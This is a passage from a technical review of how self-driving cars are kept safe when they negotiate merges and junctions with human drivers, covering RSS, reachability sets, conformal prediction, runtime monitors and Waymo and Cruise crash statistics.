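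*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, explains that each distance has a "proper response", a way of driving that avoids a collision as long as the other drivers behave within a prescribed range. A car has to begin this response whenever the distance is too short, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses this rule to formally verify the model. The response can be harsh because it ignores comfort. When two cars approach each other in the same lane, both have to brake, so the proof also relies on the human driver braking.

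The same formula shows how RSS would handle the negotiation at the original speed of 5 metres per second. If the self-driving car is 4.5 metres long and enters only when the distance is sufficient both behind the lorry and in front of the human driver, the first set of values requires 6.6 metres on each side. That makes a gap of 17.7 metres, including the car's length, but the actual gap is 10 metres. If the driver begins to brake gently, the gap grows, and the distance needed in front of the driver shrinks because the driver is slower. The gap becomes large enough after about 2.5 seconds, when it reaches 13.1 metres. The car can therefore merge, but only after the driver has done most of the yielding.

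If the driver then changes their mind, the formula leaves room for half a second of acceleration before the driver brakes again. A driver who keeps accelerating will hit the self-driving car. Under RSS that driver would be to blame, which fulfils the model's aim but does not prevent the crash.

### How IEEE 2846 treats assumptions about people

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted developers and regulators to agree on the braking and response values, which they did not regard as settled. The engineering association IEEE has since published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. The 2022 standard lists the minimum assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a safety model has to consider in a set of scenarios, according to the working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. For a car following another, these might include how hard the car in front could brake. The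 working group has completed an amendment, dated 2025.

A companion document, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), recommends ways to choose these values to suit a given situation, update them as the situation develops, and check them against the safety model's output. A developer who wants to use 4 metres per second squared instead of 8 can use these methods to justify the choice, but still has to base the number on evidence about real drivers.

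The standard does not cover errors in prediction or perception, and it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. People can also disagree about what is "reasonably foreseeable", as Avride's and NHTSA's differing accounts of the same crashes show.

### Why full protection can make merging impossible

The more behaviour a planner allows for, the less room the car has to manoeuvre. On the 15-metre-per-second road, a self-driving car that kept 27.8 metres clear both ahead and behind would need a gap of about 60 metres, or four seconds of travel. Even with the milder assumption about braking, it would need 32 metres. Such gaps are rare in dense traffic, so the car gets stuck in its lane, as it does when its planner ignores how the car affects other road users.

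The problem can be worse at junctions. A self-driving car waiting at the all-way stop, 5 metres from the patch of road that everyone needs, might have to travel 15 metres to clear it. Accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, it would need 3.2 seconds, but another car waiting at the same distance could enter the patch in 1.8 seconds. A planner that allows for this cannot start while anyone else is waiting, and if all four cars had such planners, none would ever leave. To move, the planner must again make an assumption about people, in this case that they will keep to the order of arrival.

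Forward reachability needs no list of the orders in which vehicles might pass, because each vehicle's set already contains everything it could do in any order. The computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles, but each additional set takes away free space. With backward reachability, the computation grows much faster. Adding a second human-driven car to the calculation by Leung and colleagues would require at least four more variables, for its position, heading and speed. With the same grid spacing, the number of points would rise from 10 million to about 140 billion. If the time rose in proportion, the calculation would take more than a century on their computer.

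Researchers can avoid this by checking each pair of cars separately, but safe responses to different cars may conflict. For example, braking can protect the self-driving car from the van ahead but make a collision with the vehicle behind more likely. Leung and colleagues, who tested with only one other car, concede that guaranteeing absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic.

Some researchers respond by using sets that contain a road user's position with a stated probability rather than with certainty. Others keep the worst-case method but consider a narrower range of behaviour, based on what the other driver has just done or what right-of-way rules require that driver to do.

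### Shrinking the set when a driver seems willing to yield

Tian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios*, adapt the backward set to the driver. A prediction model first estimates the other car's path. The software then considers two roles: a follower, who accommodates the self-driving car, and a leader, who expects it to give way. It updates the probability $b$ of each role $\theta$ from the driver's recent acceleration $\xi$:

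$$b_t(\theta)\propto P(\xi_t\mid\theta)\,b_{t-1}(\theta).$$

If both roles start at 50% and the driver brakes in a way that is four times as likely for a follower, the probability that the driver is a follower rises to 80%. A second such observation raises it to 94%. The software has 200 possible acceleration patterns, each with its own set computed in advance. It combines these sets, starting with the most probable pattern, until the included patterns account for 90% of the probability. When a driver is clearly yielding, the software leaves out patterns with strong acceleration, so the combined set shrinks.

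The researchers tried this on 15 recorded encounters between pairs of cars at a roundabout, all of which had ended safely. The full worst-case set flagged all 15 as unsafe. A set based on prediction alone flagged nine, and the new method flagged four. In one encounter, the other driver was yielding and stopped 6 metres away. The first two methods would have stopped the self-driving car, but the new method would have let it continue.

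The method raised fewer false alarms, but these results do not show whether it still detects real danger, because none of the 15 encounters was dangerous. It also loses the original guarantee, since it may ignore up to 10% of the behaviour in its own model.

The estimate is slow to reflect a driver's change of mind. Suppose the driver in the example starts to accelerate, which is four times as likely for a leader as for a follower. The probability that the driver is a follower falls only from 94% to 80%, and it takes three such observations to bring it below half. Each observation also covers the driver's last two seconds, so the earlier braking continues to influence the estimate. During this delay the set remains too small, and the self-driving car may already be entering the gap.

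### Barrier methods that estimate the driver's response

A control barrier function measures how far a situation is from danger. Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change*, use

$$H=\left(\frac{\Delta X}{4.5}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta Y}{2.5}\right)^2-1,\qquad \dot H\ge-5H,$$

where $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$ are the distances in metres between the two cars, along and across the self-driving car's direction. $H$ is zero at the edge of an oval safety zone. The second condition limits how fast the car may approach that edge. When $H$ is 1, it may fall by at most 5 per second, and when $H$ is 0.1, by at most 0.5 per second. If the condition always holds, $H$ never drops below zero.

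The earlier version assumed that the other driver would keep a steady speed. Quan and colleagues replace that assumption with the intelligent driver model, adapted so that the simulated driver begins to make room when the self-driving car is about to enter the lane. They combine three driving styles with three levels of willingness to react, and at first plan for the worst of the nine resulting drivers. Once the other driver is braking, the software estimates how much that driver's acceleration differs from the model's. The possible error in this estimate starts at 0.5 metres per second squared, falls to about 0.11 within 0.2 seconds, and approaches 0.05. The robust guarantee applies only after the software has confirmed the braking.

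In the simulation, an obstacle appears 6 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, and another car is close behind in the next lane. With the earlier method, the car finds no permitted action and hits the obstacle. With the new method, it changes lanes safely. This is a single scenario with one other car. To steer around the obstacle without slowing, the car would have to move 2 metres sideways in 0.6 seconds, which takes about 11 metres per second squared, slightly more than ordinary tyres can provide. The simulation also permits steering angles of up to 103 degrees. The result illustrates the reasoning but is weak evidence of what a real car could do.

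The guarantee does not cover a driver who stops yielding. It assumes that the driver's acceleration stays within 0.5 metres per second squared of the model's prediction, and that the difference changes by no more than that amount each second. If the model expects steady braking at 1 metre per second squared and the driver instead accelerates at 1, the difference is four times the first limit. The software can return to planning for the worst of its nine modelled drivers, but all nine make room once the car is close enough to the middle of their lane, so none represents a driver who sees the car coming and refuses to yield.

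### Certifying a manoeuvre that a safety rule has rejected

*CARVE* (Wang, 2026) starts when a safety rule rejects a manoeuvre, for example because the gap is too small. It searches for a small set of changes that would satisfy the rule, such as the self-driving car waiting a little and another driver slowing slightly. It then issues a certificate that lists the changes, who would make them, and what the self-driving car could do if the other driver does not cooperate. It does not try to predict whether that driver will yield.

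The amount by which the plan may ask another driver to slow down is limited to

$$B=\beta\,\min(|a_{\min}|\,T,\ v),$$

where $v$ is the driver's speed, $|a_{\min}|$ the braking rate that the plan may count on, and $T$ is 5 seconds. The factor $\beta$ depends on right of way. It is 0.8 for a driver who should yield, 0.5 if neither has priority, and 0 for a driver with priority. At the lane closure, with gentle braking of 1 metre per second squared, the plan could ask the driver to slow by up to 2.5 metres per second if the two lanes have equal priority. If the open lane has priority, it could ask for nothing.

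Wang tested CARVE on 589 recorded encounters in which a gap rule would have rejected the manoeuvre. Changes to the self-driving car's own behaviour were enough in 211 of them (36%). When the plan could also include changes by other road users, CARVE accepted 581 (98.6%), without ever requiring a driver labelled as having priority to slow down. It also rejected all 400 cases in a separate set with no acceptable solution.

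The acceptance rate is high partly because Wang included only encounters that the people involved had later resolved. It therefore cannot show how often CARVE would approve a manoeuvre that needs help from a driver who refuses. Wang also had to infer right of way in 402 of the encounters from the vehicles' positions and movements, because the map did not record it. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so they could not react to the self-driving car. CARVE currently handles only one to three other road users at a time.

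Wang states that a certificate does not guarantee cooperation. If the other driver does not slow down, or begins to and then stops, the self-driving car should switch to its fallback. But of the 574 certificates that required something of another driver, only 204 had a fallback that the car could carry out alone. In the other 370 cases, the car has to keep watching and look for a new solution. This is reasonable at the lane closure while the car is still in its own lane and can stop before the roadworks, but once it has crossed the line, there may be no new solution.

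## Statistical guarantees and warnings while driving

Worst-case planning leaves a self-driving car little room to move, but the region it avoids can be smaller if that region only has to contain the other driver with a probability of, say, 90%. Developers could compute such a region from the prediction model's own probabilities, but training often makes those unreliable. Conformal prediction instead sets the region's size based on the errors in the model's earlier predictions.

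### Turning past errors into a region

The method has four steps:

1. Developers set aside $n$ recorded encounters that they did not use to train the model.
2. They run the model on each one and measure its error. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use the largest distance between the predicted and real positions at any moment.
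3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate they accept and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In traffic, the software draws a region with that error as its radius around every new prediction, and the planner keeps the car out of it.

Suppose developers have 99 recorded merges like the one at the lane closure and accept an error rate of 10%. They then use the 90th smallest error as the radius of the region around the prediction. If the model always predicts a steady speed, drivers who yield and drivers who close the gap are both 4.5 metres from the prediction after three seconds, so the radius could well be 4.5 metres. The driver's region would then stretch from 10.5 to 19.5 metres. The back of the lorry would be at 25 metres, which leaves 5.5 metres for the self-driving car. By comparison,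 the worst-case reachable set covered the whole gap after about 1.5 seconds.

A single radius is larger than necessary at the start of the prediction, when the driver can't yet be far from the predicted position. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) compute a radius for each time step, but their guarantee then applies to each step separately. In the master's thesis *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, Prashar (2024) divides each error by the largest one at the same time step in training data, so the region can grow with time while one guarantee covers the whole trajectory.

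If $E_{\text{new}}$ is the error in a new encounter and $q$ the chosen radius, the guarantee is

$$P(E_{\text{new}}\le q)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

The guarantee holds if the new encounter is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the $n+1$ encounters are equally likely. In the example, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error is at least 90%. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the model works or how its errors are distributed, but a poor model gets a large region.

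The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 merges that the developers might have recorded. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the formula for how much coverage varies from set to set. With 99 merges, the true coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%.

The guarantee is also an average over situations, which matters more for negotiation. A region could fail for every interacting pair in nuScenes and still meet a 97% guarantee if it held for all the others, because interacting pairs are only 2.1% of the total. Developers can avoid this by calibrating on negotiations alone, or separately for each kind of driving situation, as Prashar suggests, but either approach leaves far fewer cases to calibrate on.

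### How many cases a promise needs

The position $k$ cannot be larger than $n$, so the smallest error rate that $n$ cases can support is $1/(n+1)$. Pasche and colleagues explain that for any lower rate, the method returns an infinitely large region, which always contains the true outcome but is useless. The 351 interacting pairs in nuScenes could support an error rate as low as about 0.3% if developers used all of them for calibration and none for training.

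Covering several road users at once takes more data. The simplest approach adds up their error rates, so a 1% total for five road users allows each one's region to fail only 0.2% of the time.

| Accepted error rate | Cases needed for one road user | Cases needed for five at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 49 |
| 1% | 99 | 499 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4,999 |
| One in a million | about 1 million | about 5 million |
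| One in 100 million | about 100 million | about 500 million |

Developers can avoid the fivefold increase if they score each scene by its largest error for any road user, as Prashar does. But then the road user who is hardest to predict determines the size of every road user's region.

These numbers are minimums. With exactly 99 cases and a 1% error rate, the radius is the largest error in the data, so a single tracking fault could determine it. Pasche and colleagues warn that the radius varies greatly between samples when the error rate is close to the limit.

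### The one-in-100-million argument

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that self-driving cars need error rates below one in 100 million. If a guarantee covers each 10 seconds of driving, an error rate of one in 1,000, the lowest they found in earlier work on safe planning, would allow a safety violation about every three hours. A rate of one in 100 million would allow one about every 32 years of nonstop driving. They put the rate for human drivers below one in 10 million.

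They then tested whether learned methods could reach such rates, using recordings from German highways and conditions that favoured the methods. For each test vehicle, they collected training examples that began almost identically and in similar traffic. They also gave the methods the lane the vehicle would end up in, and counted only errors in the next two seconds, because a planner would have updated its plan by then.

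Many models assume that drivers' deviations follow a normal distribution. This worked for error rates down to about 1%, but below that the actual number of violations differed greatly from the predicted number. Combining up to four normal distributions did not help. The predicted regions also became too large to use, with one sized for an error rate below one in a million spreading into the neighbouring lanes because drivers occasionally swerve.

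Methods that make no assumption about the distribution needed more data than was available. To accurately estimate an error rate ten times smaller, they needed ten times as much data. If this trend continued down to an error rate of one in 100 million, they would need trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. All the cars and lorries in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

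Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining independent parts. If a lidar and a camera system each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times, and their misses are unrelated, both miss it once in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues point out that this method does not work for predictions of human behaviour. Two models trained on similar traffic are likely to be wrong about the same unusual driver.

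In *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* (2020), Chen, Rosolia and colleagues reduced more than 140,000 three-second recordings from the US-101 highway to 17 typical movements. A neural network predicted which of these a driver might make next, based on the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles. The researchers then lowered the network's thresholds until it no longer ruled out any movement that a driver had made in a second set of recordings. The planner had to avoid every movement the network had not ruled out.

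The 15,946 recordings in the second set gave 99% confidence that the network would wrongly rule out a driver's movement less than 0.19% of the time. With 63,786 recordings, this limit fell to 0.039%, and the measured rate was 0.016%. If the limit kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of recordings, reaching one in 100 million would take about 2.5 billion recordings.

Chen and colleagues accept that their error rate is too high for real driving, but they also point out that an unpredicted movement does not always cause a crash, because the other car may pass at a safe distance or one of the drivers may brake. The error rate may therefore not need to be as low as one in 100 million. If only one in 1,000 prediction errors led to a crash, one in 100,000 would be enough. Nobody has established that ratio for negotiations, where errors probably lead to crashes more often because the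 cars are already close together.

Recordings have also become far more plentiful. The 447,000 hours behind one of Waymo's models would divide into about 161 million ten-second segments, numerically enough for a guarantee with an error rate of one in 100 million. But segments from the same drive resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than independent ones. Developers also can't use the same recordings for both training and calibration. And the guarantee would be an average over mostly uneventful driving, so it would provide little assurance about merges.

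### Extrapolating beyond the data

Pasche and colleagues try to get below the $1/(n+1)$ limit with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as floods. They fit a curve to the largest errors and extend it beyond the data. If a share $p_0$ of errors exceeds a threshold $u$, the radius for a smaller error rate $\alpha$ is

$$q=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_0}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right],$$

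where $\sigma$ describes the spread of the errors above the threshold and $\xi$ how slowly very large errors become rarer.

Suppose that 10% of the errors in 351 encounters exceed 2 metres and that $\sigma$ is 0.5 metres. For an error rate of one in 100 million, the radius is 6 metres if $\xi$ is −0.1, 22 metres if it is 0.1, and 62 metres if it is 0.2. Only about 35 errors exceed 2 metres, too few to tell these values of $\xi$ apart. Pasche and colleagues recommend using the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range, but here that would give a region larger than the worst-case reachable set after three seconds.

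They apply the method to river flooding. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that the method reaches the promised coverage only under certain assumptions and as the amount of calibration data grows without limit.

### How the car's own behaviour breaks the guarantee

Negotiation also undermines exchangeability, and more data would not solve this problem. Developers record the calibration encounters while the car drives in one way. Once its planner starts to use the new regions, the car keeps a different distance and other drivers respond differently. The new encounters then no longer resemble the calibration encounters, so the guarantee no longer holds.

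Binny and Dixit simulated this with two or three vehicles that had to cross each other's paths. One vehicle used conformal regions in the first test, and all three did in the second. The table shows how often a vehicle was outside its region and how many runs ended in a collision.

| Method | Two vehicles: outside region (target 15%) | Two vehicles: collisions | Three vehicles: outside region (target 10%) | Three vehicles: collisions |
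|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | | 43% | | 35.2% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 40.4% | 2.3% |
| Recalibrated in rounds | 12.4% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Recalibrated and retrained in rounds | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 0% |

With two vehicles, the regions from a single calibration were far too large, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three, the regions were much too small and failed four times as often as the guarantee allowed. Developers therefore can't assume that a single calibration will err toward caution.

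Binny and Dixit's remedy is to drive with the new regions, record new encounters, recalibrate and repeat until the regions stop changing. Each round moves the radius only part of the way to its new value, to avoid sudden changes in behaviour. They prove that this process settles, assuming that a small change in the regions has only a small effect on how everyone drives. In practice, the version without retraining slightly missed its 10% target with three vehicles, and its regions began to change again when they ran more rounds.

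Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that methods of this kind offer a guarantee only once they have settled, which may never happen. They add a safety allowance in every round:

$$r_{\text{next}}=q+\beta\,\lVert \pi_{\text{next}}-\pi_{\text{now}}\rVert .$$

Here $q$ is the radius that fits the latest encounters, the last term measures how much the car's planned commands will change, and $\beta$ is the furthest that one unit of that change can move another road user. In a test with simulated drones, the radius started at 8 metres. The first round showed that 1.31 metres would have been enough, but the method reduced the radius only to 3.82 metres because a larger cut would have changed the drone's behaviour too much. After five rounds, the radius was about 1 metre.

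Another simulation involved a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a prediction model that ignored this reaction. The radius of the new method's region settled at about 0.78 metres, and the method met its 90% target throughout. With a single calibration, the radius was about 0.54 metres, and the pedestrian almost never stayed inside the region for the whole encounter. Recalibrating without the allowance failed almost as badly in the early rounds, then recovered.

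The simulated pedestrian reacts smoothly, so a slightly different plan changes their walk only slightly. But at an evenly balanced merge, a small change in the car's motion can decide whether the other driver yields or goes first. If changing the car's acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared switches the outcome, the other driver's position after three seconds changes by 9 metres. $\beta$ is then at least 90 metres for each metre per second squared, and the allowance would cover the whole road. The method works best when people adjust gradually, but the guarantee is most needed in encounters where a small change can switch what they do.

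### Estimating the shift while driving

Recalibrating in rounds takes hundreds of recorded encounters, and a car cannot collect those in the middle of a merge. Prashar's planner therefore tries to estimate how much the other drivers' behaviour has shifted as it drives:

1. The software compares each vehicle's position with what it predicted up to two seconds earlier.
2. If the error exceeds a threshold, it treats that vehicle's behaviour as unusual.
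3. It then estimates how much the self-driving car's presence has increased the prediction errors.
4. It enlarges that vehicle's region to match, and the planner computes a new path.

For the third step, Prashar assumes that an ordinary error $R$ grows to

$$R'=\frac{R}{1-\gamma\,e^{-d^2/2h^2}},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the self-driving car. With the thesis's values of 0.2 for $\gamma$ and 8 for $h$, errors grow by 25% when the cars are almost touching, 14% at 8 metres and 1% at 20 metres. The software then calculates how different the enlarged errors are from the original ones, using a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence, and chooses a radius that would work for any shift of that size. For instance, a divergence of 0.01 means that a region meant to hold 80% of the time has to use roughly the 85th percentile of past errors instead of the 80th.

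Prashar tested the planner in a simulator with 100 scenes from nuScenes. To make the traffic less predictable, he changed other vehicles' speeds by up to 20% and added new vehicles near the car every four seconds.

| Planner | Regions that held (target 80%) | Time spent in a collision or off the road | Average minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the shift | 70% | 22% | 0.27 m |
| Estimates the shift while driving | 77% | 16% | 0.39 m |
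| Always assumes a large shift | 93% | 24% | 0.43 m |

The adaptive planner came closer to the target without reaching it, and it failed least often. The most cautious planner failed most often, partly because its large regions left no gap between vehicles, so it drove off the road. Even in the best result, the car was in a collision or off the road 16% of the time, which is far from acceptable for a real car.

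The guarantee also depends on the formula for $R'$, which is a guess rather than a measurement of how drivers react. The formula treats a yielding driver the same as one who is closing the gap if they are equally far away. Prashar notes that if an uncooperative driver came close, the region would grow until the planner might have no path left.

Other researchers study changes that the car does not cause. *When Environments Shift* (2026) enlarges conformal regions to allow for differences between a generative model of the surroundings and the place where the robot operates, and reports that the enlarged regions remained valid in simulation. None of the methods for reactive traffic addresses Cheng and colleagues' argument about rare events. Tests of these methods allow error rates of 10% to 20%, so they show how to maintain a modest guarantee when behaviour changes.

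### Monitors that detect a failing prediction

If no guarantee is strong enough on its own, a car can at least check whether its predictions are failing. One kind of monitor tests whether the situation is unfamiliar. It can do this by measuring how far the scene is from the training data, or by running several prediction models and looking for disagreement. Prashar describes a system that uses disagreement between models and switches to a cautious worst-case planner when it detects an unfamiliar situation. However, running several large models takes a lot of computing power, and unfamiliarity is a poor sign of trouble in a negotiation. Closing a gap is ordinary driving, so the scene can look familiar even when the prediction is wrong.

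Other monitors adjust their confidence to recent errors. BIBeR, for example, relies less on its game model after a driver departs from it. Adaptive conformal prediction similarly enlarges its prediction regions after misses and shrinks them after successes. This helps when behaviour changes, but the guarantee covers only the long-run average. Regions that fail in 10 of 100 moments meet a 90% target even if all 10 failures occur as the car enters a gap.

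Prashar's check on past predictions is a monitor of this kind, and it can raise many false alarms. He set it for an error rate of 20%, so it should flag about a fifth of normal behaviour. It flagged 21% when the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and 31% in the altered traffic, so about two thirds of the flags in the altered traffic may have reflected ordinary variation.

#### Counting only the errors that matter

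Many prediction errors make no difference to the car. If the model wrongly predicts that a distant vehicle will change lanes, the best plan is usually the same. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, therefore measure regret, or how much better the car could have done if it had known what the others would do. For each possible plan $a$, they compute the probability $P(a)$ that the planner would choose it given everyone else's real movements. The regret of the plan $\hat a$ that the car carried out is

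$$\text{regret}=\max_a P(a)-P(\hat a).$$

For the lane closure, we can use the merging game's scores (2 for going first, 0 for waiting, −10 for a collision) and assume that each plan's probability is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. If the car entered and the driver closed the gap, waiting would have had a probability of almost 1 and entering almost 0, so the regret is close to 1. If the car waited although the driver was yielding, entering would have had a probability of 0.88 and waiting 0.12, so the regret is 0.76. The measure therefore counts excessive caution as well as danger.

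Nakamura and colleagues ranked 96 simulated scenes by regret and by average position error. The worst fifths of the two rankings shared only 35% of their scenes. They then retrained the prediction model, AgentFormer, on different selections from 76 of the scenes. Training on the 20 with the highest regret reduced collision cost in difficult test scenes by 65%, compared with 33% for 20 random scenes and 89% for all 76. There were only three difficult test scenes, so the exact percentages mean little, but regret looks like a promising way to choose which recordings to train on.

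Regret can be misleading in negotiation because the calculation assumes that other drivers would have moved the same way whatever the self-driving car did. If the car waits and the other driver goes first, waiting appears to have been the right choice, even if the driver would have yielded to a car that moved over. If the car pushes in and forces the driver to brake hard, the regret can be close to zero because no collision occurred. The calculation also requires a record of what everyone did, so the software can calculate regret only afterwards. Nakamura and colleagues leave a version that gives warnings in traffic to future work.

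### Whether a warning comes in time

A monitor that compares predictions with events can raise an alarm only after the two visibly differ. Suppose the model predicts that the driver at the lane closure will brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, but the driver accelerates at the same rate. The error after $t$ seconds is $t^2$ metres, so a monitor with a 2-metre threshold raises the alarm after 1.4 seconds. That is early enough if the self-driving car has not yet moved over, because it has about eight seconds before it must brake for the roadworks, but if it began to move over straight away, it may already be partly across the line.

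The same delay adds more to the stopping distance at higher speeds. At 40 mph (64 km/h), the speed above which Zoox's fault appeared, a car covers 25 metres in 1.4 seconds. With a half-second response and very hard braking, it needs about 29 metres to stop, so waiting for the alarm nearly doubles the distance to 54 metres. A threshold of half a metre would give a warning after 0.7 seconds, but ordinary variation and tracking noise would also trigger it more often. Braking hard at every alarm puts the people behind at risk, as the motorcycle crashes involving Zoox's test cars showed.

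Hugenholtz and colleagues measure the time available by counting from the last moment a model's most likely prediction shows the wrong car going first until only one order is possible without hard braking or acceleration. In their example of AgentFormer's unstable predictions, this was 1.5 seconds. For four of their 41 pairs it was zero, so a monitor that waited for the model's prediction to become correct would have left only an emergency manoeuvre.

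They also check whether the predicted order changes more than once during an encounter. A car could use such reversals as a separate warning, because they show up as soon as the model makes its next prediction. The reversals would not reveal a model that is consistently wrong.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Prashar's prediction model ran 28 times a second and the planner 20 times, yet one version of the system still reacted too slowly when other vehicles behaved unexpectedly. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the other driver to do something that shows whether the prediction is right. To use a warning, the planner must keep a fallback available for at least that long. At the lane closure, this means staying behind the line until the car has observed the driver long enough to detect a wrong prediction.

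## What road miles, test scenarios and simulated drivers can show

To check whether a car keeps that fallback and how often its negotiations go wrong, developers can drive it on public roads, run it through prepared scenarios or place it among simulated drivers. Road driving is the most direct test because the other drivers are real, but most road miles involve little negotiation.

### Crash rates from road miles

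The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US non-profit funded by insurers, published an independent study in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even slight scrapes to NHTSA, but human drivers often don't report such damage to anyone. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 159 (22%) met this standard, including doubtful cases, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

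Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The comparison leaves out freeways, which the driverless cars did not use at the time.

Counting the doubtful cases makes the estimate cautious, but it still depends on subjective judgement. The human figures cover whole urban areas, while Waymo served only parts of them. Because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, a car can beat it and still negotiate worse than an attentive driver. The result applies only to Waymo, since other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

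In more recent figures, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, again without freeways. That is 82% fewer than the human rate of 3.77. The company raised the human rate to allow for injury crashes not reported to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit every city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

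Waymo also breaks down its injury crashes by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The intersection figure is the best evidence from road miles about negotiation, because many intersection crashes happen when two drivers both expect to go first. But the figure also includes crashes in which someone ran a red light, and the data do not separate the two kinds.

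*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it covers every company. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. A language model classified the driverless crashes from the companies' descriptions, and the difference disappeared in some checks that did not rely on this classification. The smaller share could also mean that driverless cars make fewer such turns, since a route planner can avoid them.

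Jang also found that in sideswipes between vehicles heading in the same direction, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Perhaps driverless cars often stop when an encounter becomes unclear, and another driver then hits them, as happened to Cruise's car during its left turn.

### What a good average says about one manoeuvre

A fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still handle a rare manoeuvre badly. Suppose Waymo's cars had to merge at a lane closure once every 1,000 miles, or about 271,000 times in total, and one merge in 20,000 led to an injury. Those merges would account for about 14 of the fleet's 182 injury crashes. If human drivers had a tenth as many injury crashes in the same merges, bringing the cars up to the human standard would only improve the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 83%.

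Counting the manoeuvre itself is more informative, but the numbers are usually small. Cruise had one crash in 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. To find the highest crash rate that is still plausible, we look for the expected number of crashes $\lambda$ at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing one or none:

$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda\approx4.74,\qquad\frac{4.74}{123{,}560}\approx\frac{1}{26{,}000}.$$

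The 95% upper limit is therefore about one crash in 26,000 turns. (The figure of one in 22,000 given earlier is the upper end of a two-sided range.) If an oncoming driver was close enough to negotiate with in only a tenth of the turns, the limit for those turns is one in 2,600. To show that the crash rate is below one in a million turns, a company would need about 3 million turns without a crash, or 4.7 million with one crash.

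Such uncertainty shrinks slowly, as crashes with cyclists show. Teoh and colleagues counted three for Waymo, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers. The confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's cars could have been much safer or much more dangerous around cyclists than human drivers are. Waymo's later figures, based on more than five times as many miles, show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers have.

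The software changes before enough miles have accumulated, as Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo had driven about 171 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and added roughly 16 million a month in the first half of 2026. If a software release stayed in use for a month, the fleet would make about 16,000 of the lane-closure merges in our example. Even with no crashes, the upper limit on that release's crash rate would be about one in 5,000 merges.

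Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". According to Sataua, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. These incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in any crash rate. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective measures, but the cars kept entering construction zones.

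### Building test scenarios

With a prepared scenario, developers can test a rare manoeuvre as often as they like. Many scenarios start as recordings, which software searches for encounters worth testing. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, looked for a self-driving car and another road user whose paths cross or merge, and calculated

$$\Delta=\min_t\,\lvert\tau_1(t)-\tau_2(t)\rvert,$$

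where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the times the two would need to reach the shared point at their current speeds. A car 20 metres away at 5 metres per second needs 4 seconds, and one 30 metres away at 10 metres per second needs 3 seconds, so the difference is 1 second. The researchers treated differences of up to 3 seconds as interactions and selected 50 scenes of 15 seconds each from nuPlan.

The search rule affects which encounters are tested. It could miss a driver waiting to pull out of a driveway, because the car's speed is zero and its arrival time is therefore infinite.

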